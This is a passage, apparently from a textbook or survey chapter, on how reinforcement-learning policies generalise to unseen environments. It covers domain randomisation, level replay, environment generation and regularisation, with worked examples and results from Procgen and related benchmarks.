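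Random play is an easy standard to beat. When setting the scale for Procgen scores, Cobbe and colleagues trained policies that could not see the screen. In the easy version of CoinRun, such a blind policy earns about 5. Keshari's policies earned 5.72 on new levels, far above the 3.28 earned by random play but only a little above the blind policy's score.

When a method generates its own training levels, a small gap can hide a failure. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* found that several such methods had a small gap between the original training levels and the test levels because they did poorly on both. They did well on the levels they had generated, so the policies were capable but had learned a different distribution of levels. Scoring the policy on the generated levels as well shows this mismatch.

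### Replacing the rewards with random ones

A developer can also test directly whether a policy can memorise its environments, by giving it rewards it can earn only by memorising. Zhang and colleagues divided the state space into three regions and multiplied the reward in some of them by a random number between −1 and 1. The multipliers were fixed for each training seed but differed between seeds. They trained policies on these altered rewards and tested them on the original ones.

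Policies trained on one seed learned the random rewards, while those trained on 100 seeds could not memorise them all and learned the real reward as long as enough of it remained. When the altered rewards covered every region, performance collapsed. Results on one of the test tasks, balancing a pole on a cart, are inconclusive because a policy that keeps the pole up to collect almost any positive reward also does well at the original task.

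The gap is easier to interpret in a version of the tunnel game with bushes where the developer flips a coin for each of several hundred training levels to decide which tunnel has the pit. A policy that cannot recognise levels does best by trying one tunnel and switching after a fall, which earns about 0.75, while a policy earns 1 on any level it recognises. A training return of 0.9 would mean that the policy had memorised about 60% of the levels.

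A high score on this test shows that the network and optimiser can memorise that many levels, but not that they did so with the real rewards, where a general rule may be easier to learn. The held-out return is still needed to check whether they did.

### Why the smallest gap need not win

A policy can have a small gap simply because it does badly in training. The *Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation* notes that a random policy is likely to have a gap of zero. Keshari's Miner policies had a gap of 1.55 when they sampled their actions. When they took the most probable action instead, the gap was only 0.61, but they did worse than random play.

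Even among good policies, the one with the smaller gap can do worse on new levels. In the CoinRun experiments, a shallower network trained on 16,000 levels had a gap of 1.7 points and solved 87.6% of new levels. The deeper network in the table, trained on only 2,000 levels, had a gap of 6.9 points but solved 90.9%.

We should therefore choose between policies by their held-out return. The *Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation* suggests using the gap to break ties, or when keeping performance from dropping matters more than maximising it. That second use makes most sense if the policy will be used in environments unlike the test set. If the test environments come from the right prior, the held-out return already predicts how well the policy will do.

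Training and held-out returns don't show how much better a policy could be. To estimate this, a developer with a level generator can train a reference policy on a new level in every episode, as Bertran and colleagues did for their comparison on 500 levels. The reference policy cannot overfit to a fixed set, so the difference between its held-out return and the ordinary policy's estimates how much return was lost by training on a limited set.

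This difference can be large even when the gap is almost zero. CoinRun-Platforms is a harder variant of CoinRun in which the character has to search each level for several coins. With 6,400 training levels, policies scored 11.7 in training and 11.4 on new levels, while the reference policy scored 15.9. With 409,600 levels, the score on new levels rose to 15.2, so adding environments still helped well after the gap had nearly closed. This is an exception to the advice to stop adding environments at that point, because the extra variety made the optimiser work better.

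The reference is still not the Bayes-optimal policy. It uses the same network and optimiser as the policies it is compared with, and it can be undertrained. On CoinRun-Platforms, the policy trained on unlimited levels scored 15.9 after two billion steps and 20 after about six billion.

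## Training on more environments, real or generated

The gap between training and held-out return exists because the training set is finite, so the most direct remedy is to train on more environments. This can be easy in simulation, where a level generator can supply a new level for every episode, as it does when training a reference policy. Training then optimises the average return over the generator's distribution, which equals J only if the generator draws levels from the prior.

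### When the generator has the wrong distribution

Nobody can write down the true distribution of the floors a robot will walk on, so developers usually pick a range for each uncertain quantity, such as friction or mass, and draw new values from these ranges at the start of every episode. This technique is called domain randomisation.

Rimon and colleagues prove a bound on the regret that a wrong distribution can cause. Let θ be the parameters that define an environment, f their density under the prior, and f̂ their density under the generator. For any policy π, the average returns under the two distributions differ by

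∫ V(π, θ) · (f(θ) − f̂(θ)) dθ.

If an episode has T steps and no reward is larger than C in size, V(π, θ) lies between −CT and CT. The difference is then at most C·T·‖f − f̂‖₁, where ‖f − f̂‖₁ is the integral of |f − f̂|. This distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if they don't overlap at all. Since the limit holds for every policy, it can take the place of ε in the earlier argument that the regret is at most 2ε. The best policy under f̂ therefore satisfies

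regret ≤ 2·C·T·‖f − f̂‖₁.

The number of training environments does not appear in this bound, and drawing more levels from a wrong generator does nothing to reduce it.

In the tunnel game, suppose the generator puts the pit in the lower tunnel in 40% of levels, instead of the prior's 60%. The best policy for this generator tries the lower tunnel first and switches after a fall. It averages 0.8 on both training levels and held-out levels from the same generator, so a held-out test shows no gap. On levels from the prior it averages 0.7, a regret of 0.1.

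The distance between the distributions is 0.4, so for two tries the bound allows a regret of 1.6. The bound is loose because it covers the worst case, where the policy loses as much as possible in exactly the environments that the generator produces too rarely. If the generator had put the pit below in 51% of levels, the regret would have been zero, because the same policy would have been best for both the generator and the prior.

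Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, consider a policy used in one real environment, such as a real robot, that is among the many the simulator can produce. They compare it with a policy chosen from the start with knowledge of that environment, so their measure includes the return lost while identifying the environment, which regret leaves out. Suppose some policy with memory loses at most 0.01 on this measure in every environment the simulator can produce. The policy with the best average return then also loses at most 0.01 on average. But if there are 50 equally likely environments, all of that loss could fall on the real one, where it would be 0.5.

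For continuous parameters, the guarantee depends on how likely the generator is to produce an environment close to the real one. Wider parameter ranges are more likely to include the real environment, but they also spread the probability over more environments. In practice, developers first calibrate the simulator to the real system and then randomise the parameters around the calibrated values.

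The guarantee requires a policy with memory. Chen and colleagues prove that with finitely many environments, the total loss of the best such policy grows roughly with the square root of the episode length, so its loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. A memoryless policy cannot identify its environment from past observations, and in the worst case its loss per step does not shrink. The result assumes that the policy can get from any state to any other in a limited time, so it does not cover a robot that cannot get up after a fall.

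### Estimating the prior from a small sample

A developer may have some environments sampled from the prior but no generator that matches it. Training on the sample alone is equivalent to using a generator that puts probability 1/N on each training environment. If the prior is continuous, ‖f − f̂‖₁ equals 2 for every N, so the bound gives no guarantee.

Rimon and colleagues propose smoothing the sample with kernel density estimation. The method centres a bell curve of width h on each training environment's parameters and averages the N curves. The developer then trains the policy on environments drawn from this average. If one training environment has its goal at 40 degrees on a semicircle, the smoothed distribution also produces nearby goals, such as 38 and 43 degrees.

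If the curves are too narrow, the estimate is a row of spikes, and if they are too wide, it blurs real differences. Suppose that f(θ) and f(θ′) differ by at most a constant times |θ − θ′|^α, where α is at most 1 and a larger α means a smoother density. The error from blurring is then proportional to h^α, and the error from the small sample to √(log N/(N·h^d)), where d is the number of parameters. With the width that best balances the two, the regret is, with probability at least 1 − 1/N, at most a constant times

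T · (log N/N)^(α/(2α+d)).

For α = 1, the exponent is 1/3 with one parameter (d = 1) and 1/12 with ten (d = 10). If we ignore the logarithm, halving the bound takes 2³ = 8 times as many environments with one parameter and 2¹² = 4,096 times as many with ten.

This bound grows only linearly with the number of steps, whereas the earlier bound for policies that use the full history required a number of environments exponential in episode length. The number of environments needed is now exponential in the number of parameters, d. If the parameters are all the transition and reward probabilities of an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 2 possible rewards, d is 480, and halving the bound takes 2^482 times as many environments. The approach is therefore practical only if a few numbers describe how the environments differ.

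A long list of parameters may still vary in only a few directions. For this case, Rimon and colleagues prove a second bound, which assumes the developer first compresses the parameters with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data varies most. The exponent then depends on the number of directions kept, but the bound gains a term for the compression error, and this term grows with the square of the number of steps.

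Smoothing also has to mix the training environments with one another. Suppose the parameters of a tunnel level include the arrangement of its bushes. If the curves are narrow, every generated level has nearly the same bushes as some training level and a pit in the same tunnel, so a policy can still benefit from recognising the bushes. The curves around levels with pits in different tunnels have to be wide enough to overlap.

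A developer who knows that the bushes have nothing to do with the pit can do much better by drawing new bushes at random for every episode. The only thing left to estimate is then how often the pit is in the lower tunnel. About two times in three, five training levels are enough to identify which tunnel has the pit more often. In those cases the trained policy is Bayes-optimal, and otherwise its regret is 0.1.

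### Dream environments

Usually the developer has no list of parameters, so a network has to learn one. Rimon and colleagues build on VariBAD, a meta-reinforcement-learning method by Zintgraf and colleagues. VariBAD's recurrent encoder summarises the history as a probability distribution over a short vector, and its decoder predicts states and rewards from that vector. The policy chooses actions based on the encoder's output and the current state.

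The encoder's vector at the end of an episode is based on the whole episode, so it can stand in for the task's parameters. The modified method, VariBAD Dream, applies kernel density estimation to these final vectors and samples new ones. The decoder turns each sampled vector into the rewards of a "dream environment". The policy trains on real and dream environments together. With 20 training tasks, 12 real and 4 dream environments run in parallel.

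Rimon and colleagues used the semicircle task, in which the best policy searches along the arc for a hidden goal. They tested each policy on 50 new tasks and repeated the training with 15 random seeds.

| Training tasks | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 10 | Both methods failed |
| 20 | Higher return with dream environments |
| 30 | Higher return with dream environments |
| 40 | Plain VariBAD was already near optimal |

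Generated tasks therefore helped only in the middle of the range of training-set sizes. Ten goals were too few to give a useful estimate of the prior, and forty were enough without generated tasks. Rimon and colleagues call the improvement modest and tested only one simple family of tasks.

They also tried making dream environments from random weighted averages of the training vectors, which did worse than kernel density estimation at 20 and 30 tasks, possibly because an average of points on an arc lies inside the arc, where goals never occur under the prior. In pictures of the generated reward maps, the tasks from kernel density estimation also looked more realistic and more varied.

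### Extrapolating from known physics

In some problems the developer has only one or two environments but knows the equations that govern them. For example, a sliding box loses speed at 9.8 times the friction coefficient, in metres per second per second. If the coefficient is 0.5, a box moving at 3 metres per second slows to 2.51 in a tenth of a second. From this one observation and the equation, the developer can calculate that the box would have slowed to 2.41 on a floor with a coefficient of 0.6, without simulating that floor.

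Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, generate approximate transitions for environments near the training ones. They call an environment's known parameters its context. For each recorded transition, their method picks a nearby context at random and estimates how the next state and reward would change. It calculates each change by multiplying the derivative with respect to the context by the change in context. The policy then trains on the adjusted transition as if it came from the new context.

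The result is exact for the box because the box's speed depends linearly on friction, but in general it is a first-order approximation. Chapman and colleagues write it as a "context-enhanced Bellman equation". A Bellman equation expresses the value of an action in terms of the immediate reward and the value of what follows. For sufficiently smooth environments and policies and a small enough discount factor, they prove that the error in these values is at most proportional to the square of the distance from the training context. The error also grew quadratically in a grid world small enough to solve exactly.

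In continuous control tasks, they compared extrapolation with ordinary training on the original context alone and with domain randomisation, which simulates nearby contexts exactly. They trained ten policies with each method. On a pendulum with varying gravity and target torque, extrapolation and domain randomisation both beat ordinary training, and extrapolation did much better than domain randomisation at high torques. On a simulated cheetah with different target speeds, the two were about equal, although ordinary training was best at the highest speeds. On a four-legged robot that had to run in different directions, extrapolation matched domain randomisation in most directions and did worse in some.

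These policies observe the context instead of inferring it from the history. A policy that must infer the friction from the results of its movements would need whole sequences consistent with one value, but the method shifts each transition separately. The method also requires known derivatives and deterministic transitions. The equations show what happens at a friction of 0.6, but the developer still has to decide how often to train on that value, so an error in the prior can remain.

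### Choosing which levels to replay

A developer who cannot get more levels can still choose how often to play each one. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, give each level a score after every episode and replay high-scoring levels more often. The score depends on how well the critic predicts the return. At each step, the critic's error is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

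the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state, minus the prediction for the current one. The score of an episode with T steps is

S = (1/T) · Σₜ |Σₖ (γλ)^(k−t) · δₖ|, with k running from t to the end of the episode.

The inner sum combines the current error with later ones, and λ controls how quickly the later ones lose weight. The result measures how far the critic's predictions were from what happened.

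Suppose a policy solves a level with probability p, for a return of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the critic correctly predicts p at the start. The critic's average absolute error is 2p(1 − p), which is zero for a level the policy always or never solves and largest at p = 0.5. The score therefore favours levels the policy solves only some of the time.

The replay probability depends on a level's rank. With the settings that Jiang and colleagues used for Procgen, the weight of a level is its rank to the power −10, so the second-ranked level gets about a thousandth of the weight of the first. As a result, about 90% of replays go to the top-ranked level until its score drops and another level takes its place. The other 10% go to levels in proportion to how long ago the policy last played them, which keeps the scores up to date.

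With 200 training levels per game, this method raised the average return on new Procgen levels by 28% over uniform sampling and narrowed the average gap. The gains were significant in 10 of 16 games. They varied widely: the return rose from 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish but only from 8.6 to 8.8 in CoinRun, a difference within the variation between runs. Adding image augmentation brought the average improvement to 76%.

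In a set of mazes with obstacles, a policy trained on levels chosen from a set of 6,000 did better on new levels than one trained on levels sampled uniformly from about four billion. Uniform sampling gave far more variety, but a policy learns little from mazes it cannot yet solve. Better training return explains part of the benefit of level replay, but not why the gap narrows.

Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) propose in *DRED* that level replay narrows the gap by reducing memorisation. A critic can predict every return exactly only if the network recognises the level, so a very small prediction error is a sign of memorisation, and level replay plays levels with small errors less often. In Procgen, a simple classifier identified the current level from the network's internal state 49% of the time after uniform training and 35% after level replay. Selecting levels directly by how hard they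 were to identify reduced this to 19% and gave the smallest gap, but also the lowest return on new levels.

### How replay changes the average

Uniform training maximises Ĵ, in which each training level has weight 1/N. Level replay instead maximises Σᵢ wᵢ · V(π, Mᵢ), with weights wᵢ that change during training. If the history soon reveals which level the policy is in, the best action from then on doesn't depend on the weights. Otherwise, the policy has to act on its belief about the level, which changes with the weights.

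*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a game in which a character crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple is the right choice in 70% of levels, where it earns 3, and the banana is right in the other 30%, where it earns 10. Nothing in the level shows which is right. Always choosing the banana earns 3.0 on average, and always choosing the apple earns 2.1. If replay raised the share of apple levels to 80%, the apple would appear better, averaging 2.4 against 2.0 for the banana, and a policy that learned to choose it would have a regret of 0.9 under the prior.

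In their experiment, replay kept changing which fruit was the better choice, and the policy did worse than with domain randomisation. One correction is to let replay choose the number of rooms but draw the correct fruit from the prior each time. With this correction, the policy learned to cross more rooms and choose the banana.

This simple correction prevents replay from favouring rare hidden conditions that the policy needs to practise. In a driving task, for example, any stretch of road may have invisible ice. Under the prior, ice covers about 6% of the track on average, but the policy should also handle tracks with much more. Jiang and colleagues let replay select icy tracks and correct each learning step instead. At every step, a second simulator copies the car's physical state and redraws the ice from the true belief given the history so far. The policy learns from the reward and next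 state in this second simulator, so it practises on ice without learning to drive as if ice were everywhere.

| Ice on the test track | Domain randomisation | Uncorrected replay | Replay, ice from the prior | Replay, ice redrawn at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the prior | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
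| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |

The figures are average returns over ten runs on Formula 1 circuits, with standard errors. Both corrections improve on uncorrected replay, and redrawing the ice gives a clear advantage on tracks with much more ice than usual. Uncorrected replay trained on less ice than domain randomisation, probably because returns are larger on dry tracks, which makes the estimated room for improvement larger too.

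Both corrections require the prior over the hidden parameter, or an estimate of it, and redrawing also requires a simulator that can return to any state. Neither correction makes a small training set larger. If the prior is estimated from the training levels, the corrected average is still subject to their sampling error.

### Generating new levels during training

Unsupervised environment design extends replay by creating new levels as the policy learns. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes the setting as a POMDP with free parameters, such as the size of a grid. A program called the teacher adjusts these parameters during training. Domain randomisation is the special case in which the teacher gives every level the same score.

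Many teachers select levels where the policy has high regret, which *TRACED* (2025) defines as the best possible expected return on that level minus the policy's own. This regret compares the policy with the best policy for that one level, whereas the regret we have used so far compares it with the Bayes-optimal policy. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) modifies level replay so that, if teacher and policy reach an equilibrium, the policy minimises its largest regret across all levels.

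This goal can conflict with maximising J. In the tunnel game without bushes, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret chooses its first tunnel by coin flip, switches after a fall, and earns 0.75 wherever the pit is. The Bayes-optimal policy earns 0.8 on average because the pit is more often in the lower tunnel and the policy takes advantage of this.

The best possible return on a level is usually unknown, so teachers approximate regret, for example with the average of the critic's positive errors. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing approximations fail to identify challenging levels. It proposes a new score and a generator that gets more frequent feedback, and the combination consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially in large environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum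 Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead ranks levels by p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate. None of these scores accounts for how common a level is under the prior.

Garcin and colleagues tested how much this matters in a grid world where the policy sees only the neighbouring squares. Moss tends to grow near the goal and lava tends to lie far from it, so a good policy follows the moss. Some generators produced many levels without this pattern, and policies trained on those levels had the misleadingly small gap described earlier.

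*DRED* trains a generative network on 512 levels from the prior and creates new levels by interpolating between pairs of them. Training starts on the original levels and gradually adds generated ones. On 2,048 held-out levels, the return was 1.2 times that of the next best method. On mazes with nine times the area, the policy solved three times as many levels as the next best. When the generator made small random edits to levels instead of interpolating, using the edited levels freely from the start gave a significantly worse policy than phasing them in.

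In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained policies entirely inside a world model, a network that predicts the next screen from recent screens and actions. For each of seven Procgen games, they trained the world model on a million transitions recorded from 200 levels. In all seven games, prioritising the more useful starting points and episode lengths gave higher returns on new levels than choosing them at random, for example 5.78 against 4.11 in Jumper.

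Each imagined episode starts from a recorded screen, so the 200 levels still limit the variety. The policy scored 6.20 on new CoinRun levels. In Jiang and colleagues' level replay experiments, uniform training on 200 levels of the real game scored 8.6, though with five times as many steps.

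## Penalising policies that fit the training set too closely

A developer who cannot get more environments, real or generated, can still use regularisation. It subtracts a penalty from the empirical return, or disturbs training in some other way, so that the policy depends less on the training set. Developers regularise the policy's action probabilities, its size, or the neural network that computes it.

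### A penalty on confident actions

In the tag example, the policy can guess left, guess right or look. Suppose that for each tag, training maximises the empirical return minus λ/2 times the sum of the squared action probabilities. That sum is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 1/3 for one that chooses uniformly at random, so a larger λ favours more random policies. If the only training environment with some tag has its prize on the left, guessing left gives an empirical return 0.1 higher than looking. Without a penalty, the policy always guesses left. With λ = 0.5, it guesses left 60% of the time and looks 40% of the time.

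| Penalty weight λ | Training return, one environment per tag | Population return, one per tag | Training return, four per tag | Population return, four per tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

With one environment per tag, the penalty raises the population return from 0.50 to 0.69 and lowers the training return by only 0.06. With four per tag, a light penalty helps slightly, while a heavier one makes the policy guess at tags where it had correctly learned to look.

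For a tag with a single training environment, guessing remains the most probable action at every λ, so a developer who trained with the penalty and then always took the most probable action would be back at 0.50. The penalty also does not favour looking over other actions, and in some problems the undirected randomness it adds makes a policy worse.

Most developers use an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in a similar way. Cobbe and colleagues trained policies on 500 CoinRun levels with a larger entropy bonus than usual. In separate runs, they replaced some of the policy's actions with random ones. Both changes improved performance on new levels by about the same amount, and more than any of the network-level methods they tried. They expect less benefit in games already very random.

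### Removing one environment from the training set

Tamar and colleagues use algorithmic stability to prove a guarantee for penalised policies. A training algorithm is stable if removing one environment from the training set hardly changes how well the resulting policy does. Environment i is new to a policy trained without it. If that policy does nearly as well in i as the policy trained with i, then training on i gave little advantage.

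The unpenalised maximiser is not stable. When a tag has two training environments, one with the prize on each side, the maximiser looks and earns 0.9 in both. If the environment with the prize on the left is removed from training, the maximiser guesses the right-hand side, and its return in the removed environment falls from 0.9 to 0. With the penalty at λ = 0.5, that return falls from 0.85 to 0.36.

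Let β be the average size of this change, and let returns lie in a range of width B. A theorem by Bousquet and Elisseeff, which Tamar and colleagues build on, then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √(B²/(2Nδ) + 6Bβ/δ).

We still have to show that β shrinks as N grows. In supervised learning, the standard proof needs a convex loss. In terms of returns, this means a model halfway between two others must score at least the average of their scores. Policies don't satisfy this condition. For example, in a two-step game that pays 1 for taking the same action twice, always going left and always going right both earn 1. The policy halfway between them picks left or right at random at each step and earns 0.5 on average.

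Tamar and colleagues use a weaker property, quadratic growth. With an L2 penalty of weight λ (based on squared action probabilities), a policy at distance d from the best one falls short of the best penalised return by at least an amount proportional to λd². They derive this from an analysis of mirror descent, an algorithm that improves a policy in steps while limiting how far each step moves it. Shani, Efroni and Mannor had shown that mirror descent converges quickly with such a penalty, even though the objective is not convex. The inequality behind this result holds for any starting policy, and summing it over all the steps gives the quadratic growth bound.

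In a simplified setting, the rest of the argument is short. Let π be the best policy with all N environments, π′ the best policy without environment j, and d the distance between them. By quadratic growth, π beats π′ by at least λd² on the full training set. But π′ is the best policy for everything except j, and j contributes only 1/N of the average. The advantage of π is therefore at most 1/N times the difference between the two policies' returns in j. If returns change by at most L per unit of distance, this is at most Ld/N. Hence λd² ≤ Ld/N, which gives

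d ≤ L/(λN),

and the return in any environment changes by at most L²/(λN).

Policies with memory complicate this argument, because a change in the policy matters only at histories the policy reaches. The lower limit λd² weights each history by how often it occurs across the training set, but the upper limit Ld/N weights it by how often it occurs in environment j. If j produces histories that the other environments never do, the two limits can no longer be combined.

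Tamar and colleagues therefore need an extra assumption. One option is to assume that, for any policy, no history is more than D times as likely in one environment as in another. The tunnel game violates this, because a fall in the upper tunnel is certain in some levels and impossible in others. Adding noise to every transition makes D finite, but D can still be as large as q^T, where T is the number of steps and q is the largest ratio for a single step. With q = 2 and T = 10, D can reach 1,024, and the bound contains D².

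The alternative is to assume that the prior contains finitely many environments, the rarest with probability P_min. A large training set then contains many copies of each, so removing one copy changes little.

### The bound in numbers

For the finite case, suppose an episode has T steps, the policy has |A| actions, and the reward per step varies by at most C. Leaving out terms that shrink exponentially with N, Tamar and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

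regret ≤ 2λT + √(C²T²/(2Nδ) + 24·C³T³|A|/(δλN·P_min)).

The term 2λT accounts for the penalty's distortion of the objective, and it grows with λ. The square-root term shrinks as λ grows, because a stronger penalty makes training more stable. With λ = N^(−1/3), both terms shrink at the same rate as N grows.

With C = 1, T = 10, four actions, δ = 0.1 and P_min = 0.1, the bound is about 20/N^(1/3) + 3,098/N^(1/3) = 3,118/N^(1/3). Regret cannot exceed 10 in this problem, so the bound is uninformative until N passes about 30 million. Multiplying λ by 18 minimises the bound for these values, but N must still exceed about 1.3 million before the bound is informative.

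A developer in this situation would not need the penalty. If the rarest environment has probability 0.1, there are at most ten distinct environments, and the developer soon learns how common each one is. The argument we used for a generator with the wrong distribution, applied to the sampled frequencies, shows that the expected regret of the unpenalised maximiser is at most 30/√N. This bound is 1 for 900 sampled environments, whereas the stability bound with λ = N^(−1/3) falls to 1 only at about 30 billion. The factor P_min can also bring back exponential growth in T, as in the example with T-digit identifiers, where P_min is 2^(−T).

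The theorem's bound falls in proportion to N^(−1/3), where N is the number of training environments, so using eight times as many halves it. The number of possible histories does not appear in the bound. Under the theorem, the penalty should weaken as the training set grows, but slowly enough for training to remain stable.

### A charge for every decision in a plan

A penalty can instead limit how many separate decisions a policy makes. Ye and colleagues use one in DESPOT, the planner from the adventurer and treasure example. DESPOT plans one action at a time, using K sampled scenarios (usually 500). It searches a tree that branches on every possible action, but only on the observations that follow that action in at least one scenario. With |A| actions and |Z| observations, a full tree of depth D has about (|A||Z|)^D nodes, while DESPOT's has about |A|^D·K. In large problems, DESPOT builds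 only the most promising parts of its tree.

A plan chooses an action at some of the nodes and follows a simple default policy everywhere else. DESPOT looks for the plan π that maximises

V̂(π) − λ|π|,

where V̂ is the average discounted return over the scenarios and |π| is the number of nodes at which the plan chooses an action. It works backwards from the ends of the tree. At each node it compares the default policy with the best action, minus the charge λ, and weights the returns by the share of scenarios that reach the node.

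Suppose λ is 0.1. At a node that 250 of the 500 scenarios reach, an action has to gain more than 0.2 per scenario over the default policy to outweigh its penalty. At a node that only five scenarios reach, it has to gain more than 10, so the required gain is larger where the estimate is less reliable because it rests on fewer scenarios.

The version of the adventurer problem with 50 sensor readings shows the effect. About half of the scenarios survive the first move, which leaves about five for each reading. The treasure is three moves further on, and each surviving scenario has a one-in-eight chance of reaching it. The unpenalised plan drives on after a reading if at least one of its scenarios reaches the treasure, which happens for about half of the readings, and otherwise stays put. The plan therefore seems to avoid wrecks that no sensor could predict. If we ignore discounting, this raises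 the estimated value of setting out from about −1.6 to about 1.

Driving on requires at least three decisions, so its penalty is at least 0.3. If one of the five scenarios reaches the treasure, driving on appears to gain 17 per scenario, but the group contains only 1% of the scenarios, so this adds 0.17 to the plan's value. The gain is smaller than the penalty, so the planner chooses to stay.

Ye and colleagues prove that if some small plan π is nearly optimal, DESPOT can find a plan that is nearly as good with on the order of |π|·ln(|π||A||Z|) scenarios. The proof uses a union bound, like the one for a finite class of policies, but treats plans of each size separately, so a small plan gets a smaller error margin than a large one. For a plan with 100 decisions and five actions, going from 30 possible observations to 1.5 million only raises the logarithm from about 10 to about 20. The guarantee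 covers a fraction of π's value, minus an error term that grows as the fraction approaches 1. If every good plan is large, DESPOT may need exponentially many scenarios.

Ye and colleagues used separate data to choose λ for each problem from 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. In Pocman, a partially observable version of Pac-Man with 1,024 possible observations, the penalty raised the average return from 270 to 318. It also clearly improved performance in Laser Tag, which has about 1.5 million observations. In Rock Sample, the best λ was zero even with more than seven million states, because there are only three possible observations, so each one keeps many scenarios.

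The number of units in a neural network is a less reliable measure of size. Arumugam and colleagues trained policies in a learned model of Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task. As they increased the number of hidden units from 1 to 2,000, return in the model kept rising, but return in the real task fell beyond about 250 units. On CoinRun, by contrast, Cobbe and colleagues found that a deeper and wider network did better on new levels. Developers therefore often keep a large network and restrict what it can learn.

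### Weight decay, dropout and altered images

Weight decay penalises the large weights a network needs to turn a small detail of the picture into a confident action, so the network is less likely to learn to act on that detail unless it is often useful. Dropout sets randomly chosen features inside the network to zero during training, so the policy cannot rely on any one of them.

Cobbe and colleagues tried a range of strengths for weight decay and dropout on 500 CoinRun levels. Both noticeably narrowed the gap, but weight decay narrowed it more. The best penalty weight was 0.0001 and the best dropout probability was 0.1. Training with dropout took longer to converge, so they ran it for twice as many steps. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that the noise some regularisers add also helps policies to explore, so a higher return does not always mean less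 overfitting.

Batch normalisation, which rescales features using the averages of the current batch of training data, also gave a significant improvement. But combining it with weight decay and Cutout worked only slightly better than using any one of the three, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the methods address similar causes. In the later experiment by Bertran and colleagues, weight decay barely changed the return on new levels. The results may differ partly because only Bertran and colleagues used policies with memory.

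Image augmentation crops, recolours or otherwise alters the picture in ways that should not change the right action. If the background colour keeps changing, a policy cannot use it to recognise a level. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) found that random cropping and Cutout significantly improved returns on new levels of the Procgen games BigFish and StarPilot. The gain was smaller in Jumper, where levels differ in layout and a good policy probably needs memory.

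The best alteration depends on how the environments differ. In the same paper's tests of CoinRun policies on levels with unfamiliar visual themes, colour changes helped more than cropping. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), cropping is best in 9 of the 16 Procgen games, and 5 games benefit significantly from changes to colour and similar properties. In Climber, for example, backgrounds vary greatly between levels, so recolouring makes sense. In the tunnel game, recolouring the bushes would not hide their arrangement. Blanking out parts of the picture might, but could also hide the fall that the policy needs to remember.

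*Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduces DrAC, a regularisation method that penalises differences in the policy's action probabilities or predicted returns between an original image and an altered version. With the best alteration for each game, DrAC gave higher returns on both training and new levels than simply training on altered images.

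Other methods alter the features inside the network. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) randomly swaps features between neighbouring positions. After training on 500 levels, its policies scored higher on 1,000 new levels than policies trained with dropout or ordinary image augmentation. The method beat the best earlier reinforcement-learning methods in 7 of Procgen's 16 games. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) finds that many methods that remove information are unreliable on new tasks. It trains a network to ignore unnecessary relations between parts of the state, which significantly improved generalisation on Procgen tasks.

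### Separate networks and paired policies

A critic needs more information about the level than an actor does. If they share a network, training the critic encourages features that identify the level, which the actor can use to memorise actions. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Convergence*, credit Raileanu and Fergus (2021) with showing that the critic's need for information can cause overfitting. Separate networks keep the critic's features away from the actor, but the actor then loses any useful features it would have learned from predicting returns. Several methods therefore separate the networks and transfer selected information between them by distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs. Measurements by Garcin and colleagues support this mechanism, but we can't tell from them how much separation raises the return on new levels.

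Xie and colleagues use distillation between two complete policies, which start from different random weights and collect their own episodes. Each maximises its own return minus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. If coins are always on the right when the background is red in one policy's data, that policy may learn to go right on red backgrounds. If the other policy's data include red backgrounds with coins on both sides, the rule fails there, and the penalty for disagreement discourages it in both policies.

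In the experiments, both policies trained on the same 500 levels of each Procgen game, so they differed only in their starting weights and in what happened in their episodes. A coincidence that holds throughout the 500 levels could still mislead both. Even so, returns over the full distribution of levels rose sharply:

| Weight α | BigFish | Chaser | Dodgeball | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.92 | −0.50 | 3.99 |
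| 0.1 | 9.87 | 4.35 | 11.94 | 10.97 |
| 1 | 16.11 | 5.66 | 13.23 | 11.28 |
| 10 | 7.69 | 4.35 | 2.31 | 8.54 |

In some games, returns without distillation are so low that distillation may help partly by making learning easier, not only by reducing overfitting. FruitBot gives clearer evidence of reduced overfitting. When Xie and colleagues doubled the ordinary policy's network size, batch size and number of training steps, its training return nearly matched that of the paired policies, but its return on new levels remained far lower.

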